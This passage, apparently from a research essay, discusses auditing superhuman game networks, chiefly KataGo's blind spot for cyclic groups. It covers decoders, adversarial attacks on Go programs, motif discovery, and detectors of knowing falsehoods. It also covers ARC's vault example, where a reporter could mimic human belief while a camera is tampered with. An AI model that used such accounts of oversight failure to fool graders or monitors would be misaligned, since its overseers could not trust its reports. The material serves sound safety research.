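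Chess offers a little evidence on fixed lists of concepts. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested an earlier commentary system that ranks 21 human concepts by reading a chess engine's activations with probes, then passes the top five to a language model. They scored explanations by how well the ideas in them separated good from bad positions that the system had not seen. With the concept list, the language model scored 0.051 out of 1, hardly better than the 0.031 it scored without the list. The score doesn't measure whether an explanation matches the engine's computation, so a list of concepts might do better at revealing what a network represents.

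Researchers can also look for concepts without naming them first. Press and Golubev describe work by Schut and colleagues (2025), who compared AlphaZero's activations along strong and weak lines of play and kept the differences that another network could learn. Schut and colleagues conveyed these concepts to four grandmasters through example positions, without defining them in words. A similar method might work for KataGo's mistakes. Researchers could group the flagged positions by their activations and ask a Go player to work out what the positions in each group have in common.

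### Rare errors and false alarms

Even an accurate decoder would produce mostly false alarms. Assume that one position in 10,000 contains the error, that the decoder flags 90% of those positions, and that it wrongly flags 1% of the rest. All three figures are invented for illustration. A million positions then contain 100 errors, of which the decoder catches 90, but it also flags 9,999 sound positions. With $p$ for the share of positions that contain the error, $r$ for the hit rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

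$$\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}=\frac{90}{90+9{,}999}\approx 0.9\%$$

The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the hit rate, because raising the hit rate from 90% to 100% would add only ten real alarms.

| Change to the assumptions | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Error in 1 position in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Error in 1 position in 100,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
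| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Second check that keeps 90% of real alarms and 5% of false ones | 81 | 500 | 14% |

The second check helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the decoder's. The same decoder would probably repeat many of its mistakes if asked again. Filling one of the supposed eyes and running KataGo again would be a better check, because it tests the network directly.

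Ranking positions by the decoder's suspicion scores could help even more. Suppose the scores for sound positions follow a normal distribution, and the scores for positions with the error follow the same distribution shifted upwards. The hit and false-alarm rates above imply a shift of about 3.6 standard deviations. A threshold that flags only one sound position in 100,000 would then catch about 26 of the 100 errors, alongside ten false alarms. An expert could read those 36 positions in an afternoon. However, this estimate depends entirely on the most extreme scores, and a real decoder's may not fit a normal distribution. If the decoder sometimes reports nonexistent eyes with high confidence, those false reports could fill the top of the list.

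Even if only 0.9% of alarms are real errors, the decoder could still help reveal a flaw, because an expert needs to recognise only one example. An expert who checked the alarms in random order, spending three minutes on each, would need about 112 alarms, or five and a half hours, per real error. Without the decoder, they would need to read about 10,000 positions, or 500 hours' worth. An expert would recognise the error with rings on sight, but neither list would help much with an error that people also make.

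### What the alternatives cost and deliver

Adversary training is the method a language decoder has to beat, because it found the flaw. Wang and colleagues had a usable attack well before the end of the run. After about 750 GPU days, less than 5% of the compute that went into KataGo, their adversary was winning 65% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The method needs no labelled positions and no guess about what might be wrong, and a win proves that the flaw matters in play. Around the same time, Timbers and colleagues used a similar method against a copy of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when the copy did not search and 65% when it searched 800 positions per move. Neither attack came with an explanation of the flaw it exploited, and an expert had to study the KataGo games to see that rings were the common element.

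Testing unusual positions takes much less effort. Wang and colleagues say their project was inspired by a position that one of them, Michael Dennis, had built to mislead KataGo. Random play can also expose flaws. A KataGo checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that moved at random. But the patch against premature passing stopped those losses, so random play had found the passing flaw, not the blind spot for rings. Rings big enough to matter rarely form by chance, and someone who builds one on purpose already suspects that KataGo mishandles them.

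Strange inputs can also produce errors that don't matter. Wu recalled that people had tried setting komi, the compensation for moving second, to values Leela Zero had never trained on, and that some of the larger networks gave nonsensical evaluations. No opponent could exploit these errors in a normal game.

A program can check KataGo against itself by evaluating each position with a shallow search (few visits) and a deep one (many visits), then flagging those where the preferred move changes. The ten lost positions that Wang and colleagues re-examined give a rough idea of the hit rate. KataGo found a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000. These rates are respectable, but the traps came from an early version of the adversary. Even a billion visits did not solve the five positions they tested from the finished version.

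Deep search also changes KataGo's assessment of many positions that are merely difficult, so rings would be a small part of the list. Searching a million positions at 500,000 visits each would take about 500 billion network evaluations. Searching only the roughly 10,000 positions that the example's decoder flags would take about five billion, so combining the two methods may work better than using either alone.

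Comparing KataGo with other programs would probably not have revealed the blind spot. Wu tested four independently trained programs of this type by hand and found that they made the same misjudgments about cyclic groups. Agreement between strong programs is weak evidence that their judgments are correct when they learned in similar ways.

| Method | Main cost | What it delivers | Prospects of finding rings in 2022 |
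|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary training | About 750 GPU days for a 65% win rate | Games that KataGo loses | Succeeded |
| Random or hand-built positions | A little computing and some expert time | Individual mistakes | Poor, unless someone thought of loops |
| Shallow against deep search | Up to 500,000 visits per position | Positions where KataGo changes its mind | Fair, if the set contained rings |
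| Comparison between programs | One evaluation per program and position | Positions where they disagree | Poor, because they share the error |
| Motif discovery | 100 proposals tested on 200,000 positions | Named rules in the form of code | Poor in its published form |
| Language decoder | Unknown for KataGo | Reported beliefs, and perhaps reasons | Untested |

### Automatic motif discovery

The method that Press and Golubev introduced in October 2026, BinProp, comes closest to naming patterns automatically. It searches for motifs, which are yes-or-no properties of a position such as "the player to move has more territory". A language model writes each motif as a short Python program. The software runs it on 100,000 winning positions $W$ and 100,000 losing positions $L$ and calculates how much more often it answers yes on the winning ones:

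$$\Delta(f)=\Pr[f=1\mid W]-\Pr[f=1\mid L]$$

The software keeps a motif if $\Delta(f)$ exceeds one percentage point and the motif doesn't overlap too much with a better one. The language model then receives feedback, including examples of positions that the current motifs fail to separate, and proposes another motif. After 100 proposals, the software uses the motifs it kept to explain why one move is better than another.

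To test an explanation, Press and Golubev applied its motifs to three kinds of unseen positions: good ones, bad ones, and bad ones that closely resembled the good ones. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on any of the three. In Go, BinProp raised the average score for all eight language models, and the best result rose from 0.159 to 0.314. Some of its motifs concerned groups in danger, including one that compared how many stones each player had in groups with only one or two liberties.

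This would not have found rings. KataGo's own evaluations determined which Go positions counted as winning, so a position with a doomed ring that KataGo evaluates as safe would carry the wrong label. The checkpoint also comes from after the ring training began. Finally, the software would reject a motif for large rings however well it worked, because a motif that is true in fewer than 1% of winning positions can never have a $\Delta(f)$ above one percentage point.

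The method might do better if the researcher replaced the winning and losing sets with positions where deep search overturns KataGo's first evaluation and positions where it doesn't. Motifs would then describe KataGo's mistakes. Suppose deep search overturns 1% of evaluations and catches 80% of misjudged rings, which again occur in one position in 10,000. Rings would make up about 0.8% of the overturned positions, still just below the cutoff. If the set contained only large reversals, and these occurred in 0.1% of positions, the share of rings would be about 8%, and a motif for them could easily pass. The language model would still have to propose a loop as a motif, and a recent model might do so because its training data described the attack.

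BinProp never uses the network's activations, so it could show that KataGo tends to fail on large rings but not that KataGo counts eyes twice. A decoder would have to supply the second finding. The motifs would still be a useful comparison for the decoder on the naming task, since they are already programs that anyone can run on new positions.

### Passing and gifts as further tests

If researchers tune a method until it finds rings, it may work only on rings. They can partly check for this by testing the method on KataGo's other two known flaws, provided that they freeze the decoder's training method, questions and scoring first.

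The flaw behind premature passing would be a suitable test on the unpatched version of the same 2022 network. A program can score the board exactly, so no expert is needed to establish the correct result. In every sampled game, KataGo's value head put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo lost nearly all of these games. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so this type of network can judge such positions correctly. Stray dead stones are common at the end of human games, so this flaw is easier to come across than the one involving rings. A simple program could also have caught it by scoring the board whenever KataGo passed. A decoder would add something only if it explained the mistake, for instance by reporting that KataGo treats the stray stones as already removed.

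Testing with the gift attack requires a later network. Tseng and colleagues used the attack against KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023, and Wu added positions from it to the training data in February 2024. The decoder's material would therefore have to stop before February 2024. Go players already had a name for the attack's sequence, "sending two, returning one", so this test would show whether a decoder does better when the relevant term exists. Eye counts would help little because the mistake involves a forbidden recapture.

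Success on all three flaws would be encouraging but far from conclusive. Adversary training found all three, so they are not a random sample of KataGo's flaws. Even if they were, three successes out of three would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

The cleanest test would use a flaw that nobody knows yet, so that hindsight could not influence the result. Researchers could run the decoder on one of KataGo's 2026 networks and publish the resulting list of suspected errors. They would then train a new adversary against that network, without using the list, and check whether the adversary exploited any of the listed errors. This would take hundreds of GPU days or more. If the adversary exploited none of them, the errors could still be real, because an adversary usually converges on the first weakness that works.

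### Using a decoder to guide an attack

A decoder could reduce the compute needed for adversary training, without replacing it, by suggesting where to look. The amount of compute needed is an obstacle. Tseng and colleagues ran a nine-round contest in which the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defences. The researchers called for faster ways of finding attacks, such as latent adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to a network's activations without having to find an input that produces them.

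With a decoder, a program could start from an ordinary position, move a few stones at a time, and keep the changes that increase the gap between the decoded number of eyes and the real one. The adversary would begin some of its training games from the resulting positions. Harini and colleagues have trained a language model to decide when to consult a chess engine, including about positions after imagined moves, so a similar system might even investigate suspected errors on its own.

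Such a search could find the decoder's mistakes instead of KataGo's, a risk illustrated by attacks on chess models. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) searched for sequences of legal moves that would lead a model to predict an illegal next move. One attack targeted a probe that reads the position of the pieces from the model's activations, in the hope that a confused internal board would cause illegal moves. This was not effective, and the changes that most affected the probe were almost unrelated to those that most affected the model's next move. Only 2% to 58% of the illegal moves predicted, depending on the model, would have been legal on the board the probe decoded. In many cases, then, an error in the decoded board could not explain the illegal move.

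A guided search should therefore check KataGo's own outputs at every step and discard any position that KataGo judges correctly, even if the decoder's answer is strange. A simple experiment could measure whether the guidance helps. It would train three adversaries against the same network, one from flagged positions, one from positions where shallow and deep search disagree, and one in the usual way. The decoder has helped if its adversary reaches a given win rate with the least compute, including the compute used to train the decoder. That adversary would also have to win from the start of a normal game, because an opponent can exploit a misjudged position only if it can lead KataGo there.

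## Auditing systems whose errors people cannot see from their behaviour

A network can give a wrong answer even though it computed the right one internally, because it failed to use it. This is unused knowledge. A network can also be wrong because it never computed the right answer, so that everything inside it that bears on the question agrees with the wrong output. This is a sincere error, where "sincere" means only that the output matches the rest of the computation.

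Whether KataGo represents a doomed ring as dead in a middle layer matters to an auditor, someone who checks a system before others rely on it. If it does, an accurate decoder would report "dead" from that layer while the ownership head predicted "alive", and even someone who can't play Go would notice the contradiction. If KataGo represents the ring as alive throughout, the decoder would report "alive" too, and only someone who could judge the ring independently would notice the error.

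Some tools detect only statements that a language model makes while believing them to be false. *Telling FIBS* (2026) presents probes for such statements, which it calls "knowing falsehoods". A sincere error does not fit this definition, so the probes should not flag it. *Telling FIBS* also concedes that it is hard to say in general what a model believes. One of its criteria for belief is that the model does well on training data where it could succeed only by having learned the fact. KataGo's training contained almost no large rings in danger, so its success in training is no reason to think it had learned their true status.

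### A chess network that finds the right move and drops it

Chess provides a well-documented case of unused knowledge. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, the chess counterpart of Leela Zero. To find out which move the network would choose if its computation stopped after each of its 15 layers, they cancelled the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the policy head.

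In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. They kept only puzzles where the full network, once the first correct move had been played for it, gave each of the player's remaining correct moves a probability above 50%.

A good move at a middle layer could be luck, because those layers play badly overall. So the researchers checked whether the network had looked ahead. They cut the one connection that carries information from the destination of the player's second move back to the destination of the first. In one puzzle, this lowered the probability of the right first move from 5.8% to 1.0%. In 61.6% of cases, cutting that connection had a larger effect than cutting all 4,095 others in the same part of the network at once. The network had computed at least some of the winning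 line and was using it to choose the first move.

The forgotten moves were mostly aggressive. About 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, which is sensible in most games. To test this, they used ordinary positions to find a change in layer 13's activations that made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. Applying that change recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

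The same change also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so recovering a puzzle this way does not prove that the answer was already there. The evidence for unused knowledge comes from the readings at each layer and the tests of look-ahead.

A preference for defence also explained why a different Leela network underrated an immediate checkmate, an error that Lin and colleagues traced. Removing one pawn from the board raised the checkmate's probability to 91.7%, and switching off the feature that marked that pawn had about the same effect. Anyone could test the pawn's removal without looking at activations, but they might not think to, because the pawn has no obvious connection with the checkmate.

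An auditor could have found many of the forgotten puzzles without knowing the solutions. In 97% of them, the value head evaluated the position after the right move as better than the one after the policy head's preferred move. A program could list every position where the two heads conflict like this. Conflicts between layers are harder to use, because the last layer's choice is usually better. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without the last layer was rated 1670. With both kinds of conflict, somebody still has to decide which answer is right.

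### Which kind of error the rings produce

KataGo's policy and value heads don't conflict in this way on rings. In the games it lost, the policy head left the ring undefended and the value head confidently predicted a win. With enough search, the chess engine solved the puzzles it had forgotten, presumably because its value head already favoured the right moves, but KataGo kept choosing losing moves even with a billion visits.

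Both facts suggest that the error is sincere. The main evidence against this comes from the last few moves before a capture, when KataGo's input includes the ring's exact number of liberties and the network can still misjudge the ring. But that number is only evidence that the ring is in danger, and a network can receive it without computing that the ring is dead. KataGo is probably sincerely wrong about the ring's status, and near the end it also fails to use information that should have corrected the error.

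That reading could change, because nobody appears to have run Sandmann and colleagues' layer-by-layer test on KataGo's rings. A researcher could apply the ownership head after each of the 40 blocks and look for a layer where it marks the ring as dead. The test would need living rings as a control, since the head might mark every surrounded group as dead at an early layer. *MechELK* (2026), a framework for finding hidden knowledge in language models, measures this risk as the share of cases without hidden knowledge that a method wrongly counts as having it.

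### Signs of failure in a robot

Activations can also contain signs that a model will fail without containing the right answer. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) looks for such signs in OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In 500 simulated runs across ten household tasks, such as putting two coffee pots on a stove, OpenVLA succeeded 51.6% of the time.

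They trained a simple classifier to predict failure from the model's recent activations. A warning is useful only while the robot can still succeed, so they also estimated a point of no return for each failure. They restored saved moments from the simulation, let the robot continue from each one several times, and found the moment after which the robot's estimated chance of success stayed at 10% or less.

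Before that point, the classifier gave a failing attempt a higher risk than a successful one 71% of the time, with a plausible range of 62% to 79%. Its usefulness depends on the risk level that triggers the alarm.

| Predicted risk that triggers an alarm | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures flagged in time | Median warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 70% | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
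| 90% | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

An attempt could last up to 520 steps, so even the shortest median warning leaves some time to intervene. But the strictest alarm misses two-thirds of the failures, and the most sensitive one interrupts most of the attempts that would have succeeded.

These results don't show that the robot "knows" it will fail. The activations came from the model's first layer, which may represent the scene more than any plan. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, with 80% success on one and 12% on another, so a classifier could beat chance just by recognising the task. Rogers and colleagues' baseline takes no input, so comparing against it can't rule this out.

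The classifier also needed hundreds of attempts with known outcomes. A researcher in early 2022 had plenty of ordinary lost games to train on, but hardly any that KataGo had lost because of a ring. A similar warning for KataGo would also have to come while the ring could still be saved, which in Pelrine's annotated game meant by move 189.

### What grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero

People may need ideas they don't yet have to judge a superhuman program's plan. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether strong players could learn such ideas from a chess network.

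They defined a concept as a direction $v$ in the network's activations. To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a worse alternative, and recorded the activations $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ at each move $t$. They then looked for the sparsest direction that was at least as strong along the preferred line:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t$$

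The researchers kept a candidate concept only if an earlier AlphaZero checkpoint that rarely found the relevant moves could learn from examples of it. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They removed about a quarter of the rest because human games could account for those concepts as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they matched AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved overall, and their combined scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and note that studying the solutions may have helped partly by prompting the players to look for stranger moves in general.

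For an auditor, the main limitation is that an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The experiment shows that experts can learn some of a superhuman program's ideas, but not that they can tell the good ones from the bad. If someone had applied the same method to KataGo in 2022 and extracted its misjudgment of rings, professionals could have learned to leave doomed rings undefended, and the test would have counted that as improvement. Using a checkpoint as a pupil wouldn't have prevented this, since a network can also learn a mistake from examples.

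The players' comments were more encouraging. One grandmaster missed a quiet queen move but, after seeing AlphaZero's continuation, could explain what the move stopped, what it protected and which later advance it prepared. Following a demonstrated plan is easier than finding it, so experts may be able to check ideas they could not have discovered themselves.

### Why Go is a kind case

Amateurs understand KataGo's error once someone shows them a game, so experts did not have to learn anything very difficult to recognise it. Tseng and colleagues list other reasons why Go should be one of the easier places to build a reliable program. The best programs are far stronger than people, each turn allows only a limited set of moves, and the goal of winning already includes resisting an opponent's tricks. Auditing is also easier in Go because the rules never change, every game ends with an exact score,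 and anyone can replay a position with one stone moved.

An exact score matters because a system can't correct its own false belief with an answer key that contains the same belief. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026), researchers planted a misreading in a model and let it train on problems of its own, with answer keys that came from running code. At the start, the model gave the correct reading 3% to 5% of the time. In round 3, it did so 0% to 3% of the time when the key came from its own code, which contained the misreading, and 23% to 58% of the time when the key did not share the misreading.

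KataGo's training had a reliable check on its results, because every game was scored by the rules of Go, but self-play rarely produced games in which a cyclic group was captured. An audit therefore needs test cases that expose the error as well as an independent way to check the answers. For KataGo, the adversary supplied those cases.

### When nobody can check the answer

Other fields may have no such judge. ARC illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI operates complicated machinery to protect a diamond. The AI chooses actions by predicting what the security camera will show, and people approve the predictions that look good. A clever enough plan could swap the diamond for a fake, or interfere with the camera, and still look good.

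ARC's proposed remedy is a reporter, in effect a decoder, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answers. Two different reporters would do equally well in this training: a "direct translator", which reports what the prediction model has inferred, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only where people are fooled, and people can't label those cases correctly for the training set. If people mislabel even a few training cases, training favours the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

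If a KataGo decoder takes the shortcut of answering as a Go player would, instead of reading the network's activations, its answers about cyclic groups are at least true. In a field where people are wrong, the same shortcut would repeat their mistake and reveal neither the truth nor the network's assessment.

ARC has good reason to expect that the vault's prediction model contains the truth, because the model correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show and so must in some way represent the tampering. KataGo wrongly predicted the results of the games it lost, so this argument doesn't apply to it. Even a perfect direct translator would wrongly report that the ring was alive. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites several studies in which language models contained relevant knowledge before they could reliably express it, but such knowledge helps only with questions that the system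 has got right internally.

Research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems that people can't fully check, runs into the same limit. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) analyses the approach of learning from cases that people do understand and applying the result to harder ones. This works if the understood cases vary enough in every feature that matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a group's safety depends on its number of eyes $e$ and on whether it forms a loop, with $\ell=1$ for a loop and $\ell=0$ otherwise:

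$$s = w_e e + w_\ell \ell$$

If no training case contains a loop, $\ell$ is always zero and every value of $w_\ell$ fits the data equally well, so training can't determine how the trained model will treat a loop. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) likewise describes the main difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge as finding patterns that still hold for questions nobody can verify.

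*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* also considers giving people a translation of the model's internal concepts, so that they understand whatever the model understands. But a person who relied on the translation would also adopt the model's errors. For example, a beginner guided by KataGo's concepts might agree that the ring has four eyes.

When nobody can check a system's final answer, a decoder may help most by breaking the answer into reasons, some of which people can check. It can be hard to judge whether a large group will survive a complicated fight, but a beginner can test the claim "this group has four eyes" by counting the eyes on the board. The approach fails when the reasons are as unfamiliar as the conclusion. Schut and colleagues described the concepts they had found, but warned that the descriptions might not capture them fully.

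### Inspection against attack

People played against KataGo and studied with it for about three years without exploiting the flaw, which is the basic argument for looking inside a network. A network can also do well in a test for the wrong reason, and a tester who only counts wins would mistake this for good judgment. At one stage of the adversary's training, an early KataGo checkpoint resisted its attacks on large groups better than the strongest network did. Wang and colleagues don't think the checkpoint understood the danger. It played many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, much as beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

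A failed attack is also weak evidence that a program is robust. The repaired KataGo held off the original adversary but not a retrained one. Attacks can establish only a lower bound on how exploitable a program is.

The case for attacking a system is that an adversary found KataGo's flaw when inspection had not. Wang and colleagues concluded that trained attacks may be an important way to uncover weaknesses that are hard to find by other means. A win is also evidence of a flaw without any interpretation, whereas their study of KataGo's activations could not establish the flaw's cause, even with the flaw already known. The successes of inspection in chess and robotics started from answers obtained by other means, since the chess puzzles had known solutions and the robot's failures were visible in the simulator.

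In defence of inspection, nobody had used it to look for hidden flaws in Go, so it was untested rather than unsuccessful. Tomlin and colleagues probed another Go program for words from game reviews, and no one had used a decoder to examine what KataGo computed about large groups. The adversary also relied on outside answers, because it learned from the final scores of its games.

Because attacks depend on scores, they lose their advantage when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. The adversary then either has no wins to learn from or learns to fool the grader. Inspection can still produce findings, such as a conflict between two parts of a network, but without outside answers nobody can tell how often those findings are right. Researchers have to measure inspection's accuracy first in a field where answers can be checked, such as Go, and then argue that it carries over. For a system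 like KataGo, whose games anyone can score, attack is the better-proven method today, and a decoder can add most by explaining what the attack finds.

### What a clean report would justify

Suppose an auditor runs a decoder on a network and it reports nothing wrong. How reassuring this is depends on how often the decoder would have raised an alarm if there had been a serious blind spot. Let $b$ be the probability of a blind spot before the audit, $r$ the chance that the decoder detects one, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm on a sound network. After a clean report, the probability is

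$$\frac{b(1-r)}{b(1-r)+(1-b)(1-f)}$$

With invented values of 30% for $b$, 60% for $r$ and 10% for $f$, a clean report lowers the probability of a blind spot from 30% to 16%. If the decoder would detect only one blind spot in five, the probability falls only to 28%. A rate this low is plausible. The decoders that Karvonen and colleagues trained recovered a language model's secret word in 21% of cases, even though the researchers knew what kind of thing to ask about.

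The number of cases matters as well. If the decoder examines $N$ independently chosen positions, detects a fraction $r$ of the errors and finds none, then with 95% confidence errors occur in at most about

$$\frac{3}{Nr}$$

of such positions. For 10,000 positions and a detection rate of 60%, the limit is one in 2,000. An error that occurred in one position in 10,000, as misjudged rings might, would fit easily within it. Nor does rarity protect a program from an opponent who steers the game towards the error.

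An auditor can estimate $r$ by planting errors in copies of the network or by using known flaws. The estimate holds for those kinds of error and is probably too high for kinds that nobody has imagined. A defensible report would therefore name the checkpoint, positions, questions and kinds of error in the trial, and give the detection rate for each kind. The auditor could then claim to have found no conflict between the network's outputs and the internal results that the decoder can read. If rules or experts can settle the answers, the auditor could add that the internal results checked were correct. Otherwise, the auditor can claim only that no conflict was found. A network whose outputs match its mistaken internal results would pass that test, as KataGo probably would have on cyclic groups.
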